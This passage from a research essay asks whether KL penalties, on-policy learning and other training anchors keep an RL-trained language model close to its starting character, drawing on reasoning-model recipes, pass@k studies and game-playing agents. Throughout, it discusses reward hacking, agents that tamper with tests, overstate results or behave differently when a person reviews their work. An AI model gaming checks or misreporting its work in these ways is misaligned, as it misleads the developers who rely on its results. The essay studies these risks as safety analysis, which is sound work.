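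*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, found that longer training on preference rewards could still lead to reward hacking. The company therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, and used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. That stage kept most of the earlier settings, apparently including a small KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

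A program that checks whether an answer equals 9,716 doesn't have this weakness, because it is as accurate on a bizarre solution as on an ordinary one. It may have other loopholes, such as the leftover cache that let Cursor's model recover a deleted function. But those exist from the start, whereas a reward model gets less reliable as the language model moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. A checker therefore largely removes the original reason for the penalty, but the penalty still limits how far the model can move toward higher reward and requires developers to keep a second model in memory.

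### What reasoning recipes do now

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in R1 but updated the reference model during training. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, the company replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. DeepSeek explains that a model can diverge a long way over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore measured distance from a recent checkpoint rather than from the base model.

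*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of thought can diverge significantly from where it started. That shows the penalty would get in the way, but it doesn't rule out that the penalty also protects something. Training with the full recipe raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30 points with plain GRPO to 50, but the paper's breakdown of the gain doesn't include dropping the penalty, so the results don't show how much that helped.

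Other developers also dropped the penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out of Dr. GRPO, a simplified version of GRPO that they also published in March 2025. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the general argument for removal, which is that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports that the model diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a reference copy isn't worth the compute. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in leaving the penalty out.

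*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues instead for keeping the KL penalty, at least for models that can already write coherent chains of thought. NVIDIA started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that a small penalty kept training stable and outputs diverse. As the run went on, however, the penalty could dominate the objective and shrink the updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that standard training with a fixed reference stalls this way after a few hundred steps. When validation scores fell or leveled off, NVIDIA did a hard reset, which made a recent copy of the model the new reference and cleared the optimizer's accumulated state. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Wu and colleagues also list periodic resets among the components of ProRL.

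The open recipes from 2026 that give their settings are mostly small, and they also differ:

- *TACLer* (2026) removes the penalty to "unlock the full potential" of the model and says that this doesn't affect stability.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, does without a penalty because two models would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs.
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without one when the reward came only at the end of a task. In those experiments, which trained models from scratch, the penalty measured distance from the copy that had just produced the rollouts, so its purpose was stability and it could not preserve anything from pretraining.

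| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | None | None |
| Dr. GRPO | None | None |
| *Magistral* | None | None |
| *UloRL* | None | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalls |
| *TACLer* | None | None |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | None |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO trained from scratch | 0.04 | The copy that produced the rollouts |

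Outsiders mostly don't know what training settings closed laboratories use. ByteDance's *DAPO* paper complains that OpenAI concealed key technical details of its o1 model. Outsiders therefore can't say whether the largest commercial runs use a KL penalty, and anyone who attributes a commercial model's odd behavior to the lack of one is guessing.

### What a moving reference permits

When the reference model is periodically replaced, the KL penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from where it started. Suppose a trait appears in 1 of 100,000 rollouts, and its log-odds rise by 0.5 between one replacement and the next. After 26 intervals, the length of the R1-Zero run, the trait appears in about 82 percent of rollouts. Relative to the starting model, this change is a divergence of about 8.9. But the penalty measures only divergence from the current reference, and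 the trait never contributes more than about 0.03 between neighboring references.

Even a fixed reference allows large changes when rollouts are long. Suppose a trained model diverges from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token (nats are the units of divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms). Shifting an even choice between two words to a 57–43 preference produces roughly that much divergence, and no reader would notice it in a single sentence. Over 10,000 tokens, it adds up to 100 nats. Every token in a typical output still looks ordinary, but the output as a whole is about $e^{100}$ (roughly $10^{43}$) times less likely under the reference model than under the trained one.

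If the reward for a correct answer is 1, a coefficient of 0.001 turns those 100 nats into a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward. With a coefficient of 0.0001 the penalty is 0.01, and with 0.04 it is 4, which exceeds the reward. The same formula can therefore restrict the model tightly or hardly at all, depending on the coefficient and the length of the rollouts.

### Why the figure doesn't identify what changed

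A divergence of 100 nats could reflect a slight preference for certain words, a new method of solving problems or a change in the model's goals. The size of the figure is a poor guide to its importance:

| Change from the reference model | Divergence per rollout |
| --- | --- |
| A 57–43 preference between two equally natural words at each of 10,000 tokens | About 100 nats |
| Always solving a problem that the reference solved once in a million tries | 13.8 nats |
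| Tampering with the tests in 10 percent of tasks instead of 0.1 percent, with everything else unchanged | 0.37 nats |

The last change would worry a developer most, but it barely increases the penalty. The penalty depends on the probability of the text, so a model can keep it low while writing fluent, natural paragraphs that lead to an unusual decision. If the decision takes only a few tokens, the paragraphs around it can stay close to what the reference model would have written.

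Developers also compute the penalty only on the prompts they train on. Because the same weights produce all of a model's responses, a model that has stayed close to the reference model on mathematics problems may have moved further from it in conversations about its own shutdown. To find out whether its values have changed, researchers would have to put both models in situations where those values affect behavior and compare how often each one takes a given action.

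### Anchors other than the penalty

Without the KL penalty, several other parts of ordinary training still limit how far a model moves from its starting point, though none of them was designed to preserve a character.

Clipping only weakly limits how far a model can move over a long run. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a token that starts at 1 percent probability could pass 50 percent after 22 batches if every batch raised it to the limit. *DAPO* raises the upper threshold to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can become likely faster, which shortens this to 16 batches, and *Scaling Up RL* raises it to 0.4. DeepSeek used a threshold of 10 for R1, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before clipping takes effect. According to its report, lower values discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while higher ones risked instability.

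Small learning rates and early stopping limit the total change more directly. The learning rate scales each change to the weights. DeepSeek used 0.000003, *DAPO* used 0.000001, and *Through the Valley* (2025), which studied small models, used 0.0000005 with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient and other settings over 18 runs of a small web agent, and its title attributes the failure to the learning rate. But if the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction, a lower rate only delays the change unless developers also stop early. DeepSeek's 400-step limit on training with preference rewards is a form of early stopping.

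Developers can also mix in older kinds of data so that the model keeps practicing what it did before. OpenAI did this with pretraining text for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. DeepSeek interrupted R1's reinforcement learning with a round of supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The others covered writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself, and some were reused from the company's earlier assistant. This method probably affects persona most directly, because the data includes prompts whose answers reveal a character. But it preserves only the behavior in the examples, and a polite answer to a factual question is little evidence of what an agent will do when it finds a flaw in a test.

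Low-rank updates restrict which changes to the weights are possible. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-32 addition has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Target Policy Optimization* used rank-32 LoRA with a KL coefficient of 0.001 on grade-school mathematics. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not how far it can move in each, so the model might still learn one strong new habit.

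Developers can average a model's weights from different points in training. Including the starting model in the average pulls the result back toward it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the average as the reference for the KL penalty, and recent versions count more heavily in it. This resembles resetting the reference to the current model gradually, over many steps. If the reference takes 1 percent of its weights from the current model at every step, the starting model accounts for only about 2 percent of it after 400 steps.

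### How on-policy learning keeps a model close

On-policy learning is the remaining limit on how far the model moves, because a model that learns from its own samples tends to find solutions close to what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this without a KL penalty in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which its developers had already fine-tuned as an assistant, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning across dozens of training settings, then tested the models on unrelated skills they had before this training.

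GRPO improved the new skill while leaving the old ones nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The divergence between the trained model and the starting model on the new task predicted the loss. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

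In a toy image-recognition task, where the researchers could run training to completion, the figure was 96 percent. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 percent, depending on how they measured it. This is a reason to doubt anchors that restrict weights, such as low-rank updates, because a model can forget a lot even when its weights change little.

To find out why GRPO stayed close to the starting model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own samples, and two learned from fixed examples. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they used wrong answers. In the toy task, however, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model's own answers,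 and a network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how close the training target was to the starting model, and on-policy sampling is one way of keeping it close.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions, this kind of training converges to the successful model that diverges least from the starting model. Without a penalty, though, the simple score model from earlier sections nearly stopped using the rarer of two correct methods, which the closest successful model would have kept. The proof treats training as alternating between fully reweighting toward success and returning to the nearest model the network can represent, but ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily follow that path.

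The two outcomes are still close in divergence, at 1.39 and 1.54 nats from the starting model. A model can therefore be near the minimum divergence and have lost most of a less common way of working. A tiny KL penalty would in principle favor the more varied outcome, but with a coefficient of 0.0001 the penalties differ by only 0.000015 in units of reward, a difference that the noise in training would probably hide.

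These results support the starting-point view. They also give some support to the selection view, because a model that keeps its old skills may keep its old character as well. But the benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and competence rather than character, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Also, even if training always favors the solution closest to the starting model, that solution can be far away when the task is hard. If the starting model would succeed at a task once in $10^{20}$ tries, every model that reliably succeeds is at least 46 nats away.

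### Is the penalty a safety measure?

The argument for treating the KL penalty as a safeguard assumes that developers start from a model they have tested and trust. If later training stays near that model, a behavior it almost never shows should find it hard to become common. Developers of game-playing agents have used a similar penalty to keep play close to that of humans. Byrnes's argument that imitators are not ruthless by default also supports this view, since the penalty keeps the model near one that learned by imitation.

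A real guarantee lies behind this. Suppose the trusted model does something harmful in one rollout out of a billion. The total divergence then sets a ceiling on how often the trained model can do it:

| Divergence per rollout | Highest possible rate of the harmful act |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 nats | 0.08% |
| 1 nat | 6% |
| 100 nats | 100% |

At 100 nats, which a long rollout can reach through word choice alone, the guarantee rules out nothing. At 0.01 nats, the act must stay rare but can still become about 800,000 times as frequent. An agent that performs millions of tasks could then commit hundreds of harmful acts, up from practically none. The penalty also does little to preserve rare good habits. If the trusted model raised a safety concern in 1 percent of rollouts and the trained model never does, the divergence is again only about 0.01 nats.

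Developers usually penalize divergence from the reference model rather than cap it, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose honest work succeeds 80 percent of the time, while an exploit that the reference model would use once in a million rollouts always succeeds. Switching entirely to the exploit raises the average reward by 0.2 and the KL divergence by 13.8 nats. For the penalty to outweigh that gain, its coefficient would have to exceed about 0.014, which is 14 times the value DeepSeek used. A penalty that strong would also discourage the model from learning honest solutions that were equally rare at the start, because the penalty is the same for both.

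Critics can also object that the reference model has its own faults. If it cheats in 18 percent of its successful attempts and the checker can't detect the cheating, a model trained optimally with the penalty will still cheat in 18 percent of its successes. Resetting the reference makes this worse, because the new reference includes any habits the model has learned since the last reset. If a model has learned to overstate its test results before a reset at step 400, the penalty no longer discourages that habit afterward.

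I think the safety case for the KL penalty holds only if developers use it more narrowly than reasoning recipes do. They would need a fixed reference model that they had reason to trust, and they would have to keep the total divergence from it to a few nats at most on the behavior they wanted to protect. They could get closer to this by dropping the penalty on mathematics problems and applying a strong one to conversations in which the model's character matters, such as requests for dangerous help or questions about its own conduct. In those conversations, the penalty would compete much less with the reward for correct answers. Coding agents are a harder case, because the model might cheat in the same rollout that earns the reward.

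## What tests of capability limits can and cannot show about dispositions

A weak or missing KL penalty lets reinforcement learning move a model far from its starting point. To find out how far models move, researchers have mostly compared which problems a model can solve before and after training. Some conclude that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, and others that it adds new ones. These results are about skills and don't necessarily support conclusions about character.

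### Curves that cross

The usual measure of capability limits is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure shows roughly which correct answers a model can produce when given many attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays about the same.

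*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

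A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent, and training raises A to 95 percent but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 15.5 to 47.5 percent. But if each model gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, the base model's average chance of solving a problem is 96 percent, and the trained model's is 50 percent.

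Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. In their tests, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its outputs as varied as the base model's, did not close the gap with the base model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not close it either. The penalty left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because in theory it should help preserve the starting model's variety.

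Lucky guesses are a problem for this measure. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 99.97 percent chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 8,192 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six clear cases. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it probably inflates scores at thousands of attempts, especially for models whose answers vary more.

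### What a long run gains and loses

Liu and colleagues disagree in *ProRL* (2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu and colleagues, reports the ProRL researchers' argument that the crossing appears only in specialized domains where the base model was already well trained. Four of the ProRL researchers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, whose current version tests the ProRL models question by question and finds more losses than gains.

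Wu and colleagues sort questions into four categories according to which model solved them at least once. Depending on the benchmark, each model got between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. For the checkpoint ProRL-1.5B-v2, the counts were:

| Category | Starting model | Trained model | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation | Solved | Solved | 2,388 |
| Expansion | Not solved | Solved | 48 |
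| Shrinkage | Solved | Not solved | 175 |
| Out of support | Not solved | Not solved | 793 |

The trained model lost 3.6 questions for every one it gained, partly because the starting model was already strong. The starting model had solved 2,563 of the questions, which left only 841 to gain. The trained model failed 6.8 percent of the first group and solved 5.7 percent of the second.

The effect also differed by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12 percent, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28 percent in one attempt and the starting model solved 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model solved 40 percent. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3 percent)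 and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25 (83.3 percent).

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in $n$ attempts on average, a sample of $n$ attempts contains a success only about 63 percent of the time. If two identical models were compared on such a question, the second would appear to have gained it in 23 percent of comparisons and lost it in another 23 percent. But chance alone should produce equal numbers of gains and losses, and losses exceeded gains in every overall comparison that Wu and colleagues report.

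A more serious limitation for this dispute is that ProRL did not start from a base model. Its starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a product of large-scale reinforcement learning. The original pretrained model might therefore almost never solve some of the questions in the preservation row. The counts show what ProRL's own training added and removed, but not how far the final model is from the original pretrained one.

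Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been distilled in this way. Reinforcement learning with the DAPO recipe reduced the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset reduced it on none.

### Training that reaches new problems

The crossing is common, but it doesn't always occur. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves for a 7-billion-parameter model crossed on AIME at 64 attempts, while those for a 32-billion-parameter model never did. Both sizes gained coverage on a synthetic logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining text. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings. Whether the curves cross also depends on the training method. *CurveRL* (2026)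 changes how much weight training gives to different problems, and its models stayed above the base model in nine of ten comparisons, at up to 1,024 attempts. Models trained with ordinary GRPO fell below the base model in some of the same comparisons.

Ordinary GRPO works poorly on problems at the edge of a model's ability, because a group of rollouts that all fail gives no reward signal. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

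Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved. Since the teacher supplied part of the method, the result doesn't show what a model can learn from its own samples alone.

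*RL Grokking Recipe* did not use a teacher. Training with an all-or-nothing reward stalled on programming problems that the starting model never fully solved. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests each program passed, and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward once some programs passed every test. The success rate rose from zero to nearly 100 percent. This fits the earlier conclusion that a new behavior can become common if the stages leading to it earn reward.

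Agents may also have more room to improve, because what they find in one step determines what they can do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions such as "What nationality is this film's director?", which take one search to find the director's name and a second to find the nationality. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions, and the starting model, an already fine-tuned assistant, solved 77. On mathematics without search, which was not part of the training, both solved 84.

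The researchers call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but their evidence is five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for search agents. After three rounds of training, its model's average best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's in sixteen. The starting model might still overtake the trained one if both were given more attempts, since the curves in the mathematics studies often crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

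### The few tokens that carry the gain

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team looked for the specific token choices that make a trained model more accurate. The team took responses written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the base model's probabilities for each next token with the trained model's. The two sets of probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83 percent of positions for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98 percent for one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

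The base model then wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with the trained model's token substituted at some of the positions where the two models differed most. With SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per response raised accuracy from 8 percent to the trained model's 25 percent. Substituting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to 8 percent. The stronger DAPO model required 280 substitutions in the first direction and 173 in the second. Even at the positions that changed most, the trained model's preferred token was usually among the base model's top three.

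Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found something similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10 to 19.3 percent. Using the trained model's token in the base model's output at about 4 percent of positions recovered 90.5 percent of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent.

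The effect of the opening word fits the selection view, because one word can indicate what kind of document follows. "Alright" may make the base model write like someone working patiently through a problem. But most of the gain came from later choices, which simple rules couldn't reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues used a rule to force the base model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of position, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. The trained model seems to have learned when a pause or a different wording helps, which is harder to describe as a change of character.

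The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 percent of the problems at 256 attempts, versus 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. A trained model's own pass@k curve can therefore understate how useful its choices are. Zhang and colleagues caution that a finite number of attempts doesn't reveal every path a model can generate, and that their results don't show that reinforcement learning created paths the base model lacked.

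Small changes at a few positions can still greatly change the whole response because gains at each step compound, as in the earlier algebra experiments. The number of changed tokens is also as poor a measure of dispositions as the total divergence, since an agent's choice between fixing a bug and editing the test that exposes it may depend on a single token.

### One success is not a habit

pass@k asks whether at least one success exists among many samples, while a disposition is what a model usually does. The difference is clearest when pass@k counts something other than correct answers. Suppose a base model cheats on coding tasks in 1 of 5,000 rollouts, and a trained model cheats in 4 of 5. If every rollout is independent, the chance of seeing at least one case of cheating is:

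| Rollouts | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.0% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 18.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 86.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

At 50,000 rollouts, the two models have almost the same pass@k for cheating. By the reasoning applied to mathematics, training has added nothing, because the base model could already cheat. But over 50,000 tasks the base model would cheat about 10 times and the trained model about 40,000 times, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing an agent.

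The crossing pass@k curves don't show that a trained model keeps a pretrained character. A base model can write many kinds of characters, so almost any human trait will appear with enough samples. The rare cheating may have given training a character to select, as the selection view holds, or training may have built a narrow habit out of those rare cases. Either could produce a cheating rate of 80 percent, and pass@k doesn't distinguish between them.

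Pass@k for correct answers can stay the same when a model's disposition changes, because it counts every accepted result equally. For example, an agent that used to repair programs but now rewrites the tests would keep its score if the grader accepted both kinds of solution.

### A new skill without a new motive

A model can gain a new ability without changing character, so the ability alone is not evidence of a new character. Suppose a model working as a research assistant can almost never answer questions that require two linked searches, and training raises its success rate to 70 percent. If it admits that it found nothing in 90 percent of failed searches both before and after training, there is no sign that it has become less honest. The agent that Zhai and colleagues trained improved mainly at using the information it retrieved, a skill that a conscientious researcher might also learn.

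*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished pretraining checkpoints. This training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics and left scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered those other scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The results match those of *RL's Razor* and have the same limitation, because the benchmarks measure ability and not motives.

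Training can also make an existing inclination more visible by improving the skill needed to act on it. Suppose a starting model tries to tamper with its tests in 10 percent of rollouts but succeeds in only 1 percent of those attempts. After training makes it a better programmer, it still tries in 10 percent of rollouts but succeeds in 90 percent of those attempts. Successful tampering rises from 0.1 to 9 percent of rollouts, although the model is no more inclined to tamper than before. Researchers could avoid this confusion by counting attempts as well as successes, and by including exploits that are easy enough for the model to use even before training.

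### What a test of dispositions would measure

A test of dispositions would measure how often a model does something across many situations. Suppose one agent tampers with tests in 40 percent of tasks, whether the grader is automatic or human. Another does so in 80 percent of tasks with an automatic grader and never when a person reviews the work. If half the tasks are of each kind, both agents average 40 percent, but they have different dispositions. Thousands of rollouts on one prompt would not show how the rate depends on the grader. Researchers would need to vary the task, the grader and the instructions, and include tasks unlike any in training. They would also need many samples to rule out rare behavior.

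Researchers could also measure which traits occur together by prompting the starting model to play a few hundred different characters and recording how often each one tampers with tests, misleads users and admits mistakes. If the characters who tamper nearly always mislead users too, then a trained model that tampers constantly but is otherwise candid would be evidence against the selection view, because the starting model's characters rarely show that combination. The evidence would not be decisive, since people can also be dishonest in one part of their lives and honest in others.

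The most direct test would ask whether any description of a character makes the trained model's behavior likely. Let $c$ be a short persona prompt given to the base model. The remaining gap is:

$$G = \min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{trained}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

This is the same divergence that the KL penalty measures, except that the base model can first be prompted with whichever persona fits best. For the model that cheats in 4 of 5 rollouts, the choice to cheat contributes about 6.3 nats when the base model has no persona prompt. If the base model cheats 60 percent of the time when told to write as a contractor who is paid per passing test, that contribution falls to about 0.09 nats. The contractor persona would then account for nearly all of the change in how often the model cheats.

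The calculation has to cover whole trajectories, because averaging over tokens can hide a decisive choice. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is per token on average, and found that the base model assigned high likelihood to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. But a single one-in-a-million decision would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token response only from about 1.20 to 1.22. Researchers interested in character could also ignore differences in wording and compare only an agent's actions, such as the files it edits and the commands it runs.

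Persona prompts would need to be short, since a long enough prompt could list what the trained model does. Researchers could choose the best prompt on some tasks and test it on others. If a brief description of an ordinary character predicted the trained model's choices on the new tasks, that would be strong evidence for the selection view. Failing to find such a description would be weaker evidence for the departure view, because there might be a suitable character that no one had thought to describe.

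## What happened when game-playing systems trained away from human play

Researchers who built game-playing systems faced an earlier version of this problem. They often started with a network that imitated human players, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Records of human games let them measure both how well the resulting system played and how closely it still resembled human players. Moving away from human play did no harm in some games, but in others it produced agents that did well mainly in games with copies of themselves.

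### Learning with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from random play, used no human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and shogi in the same way.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can learn to pursue a goal skillfully in Go without starting from a human model, which AlphaGo alone couldn't show. AlphaZero extended the result to other games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that such agents often play in ways people find hard to understand, even when those people can question the agent's analysis interactively.

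Two features of these games make learning from scratch much easier than it would be for a coding agent. First, even random players finish a game of Go, and one of them wins, so the reward carries information from the start, whereas a program made of random tokens passes no tests. Second, Go has two players with exactly opposed interests. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains that sound self-play in such games converges to a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. The agent can therefore ignore how people play.

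### Seven players instead of two

That guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and all their orders take effect at once. Only one player can win outright, but attacks often need another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. Players often have more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, and random exploration would rarely find a good one, so DORA tried small changes to actions that already looked promising. In a two-player version of Diplomacy on the same map, it played 26 games against five leading human players, including the top-ranked one. It scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction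 for luck.

The seven-player results were very different. In each game, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent that matched its opponents would score about 14.3 percent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, combines search with networks trained on human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
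| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than a lone DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA was not simply weak. The two DORA runs used different random seeds, and each did poorly among copies of the other. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so an agent that follows one plan while everyone else follows another will fail, even if the two plans are equally good.

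Starting from human play helped, though the benefit shrank with training. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from networks trained on human games, and used a frozen human-trained network to propose moves during training. Against six SearchBots, this agent scored 36.3 percent after 50,000 updates and 28.4 percent after 300,000. Without the frozen network, a human-started agent scored 20.5 percent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 percent after 300,000, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These results fit the starting-point view, because human-started agents worked better with human-like players than DORA did. They also show that a human start alone does little to keep an agent close to human play.

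Jacob and colleagues describe an earlier result that is closer to a change in disposition. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Diplomacy agent trained to imitate people, and cooperation broke down.

### Why reward doesn't protect a convention

Suppose two players have five signals for five meanings. There are 120 ways to match signals to meanings, and each works perfectly if both players use the same one. If people use one of these codes, a pair that learns from scratch has a 1 in 120 chance of settling on it, assuming nothing favors that code. Two pairs that learn separately will probably not understand each other, which resembles what happened with the two runs of DORA.

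Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) apply this argument to language. They argue that if agents learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send each other any messages, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives a small example of the same problem. Three policies were equally good in self-play, but people could coordinate more easily with the one that followed an instruction in ordinary language.

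If every code earns the same reward, a pair of players that starts with the human code has no reason to leave it, but also little reason to stay. Two of the five messages fail if only one player swaps the meanings of two signals, but the players lose no reward if they both make the swap together. Self-play often uses the same network for every player, so one update changes them all. A small advantage, such as a shorter message, can then be enough to move them to a code that no human uses.

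### Negotiators that drifted from English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of drift in language. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve its score.

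When both negotiating agents learned at the same time, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed as an imitation of a person and trained only the other. They also gave the learning agent one update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. By their measure, the agent's language then stayed close to the imitation model's, but its behavior still changed.

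| Agent | Score out of 10 against the imitation model | Score out of 10 against people | Deals reached with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The trained agents bargained harder and often repeated the same demand in different words. The frozen imitation model they trained against tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though they scored nothing without a deal. Training against that model did more to keep the agents' language close to English than to teach them when people would lose patience.

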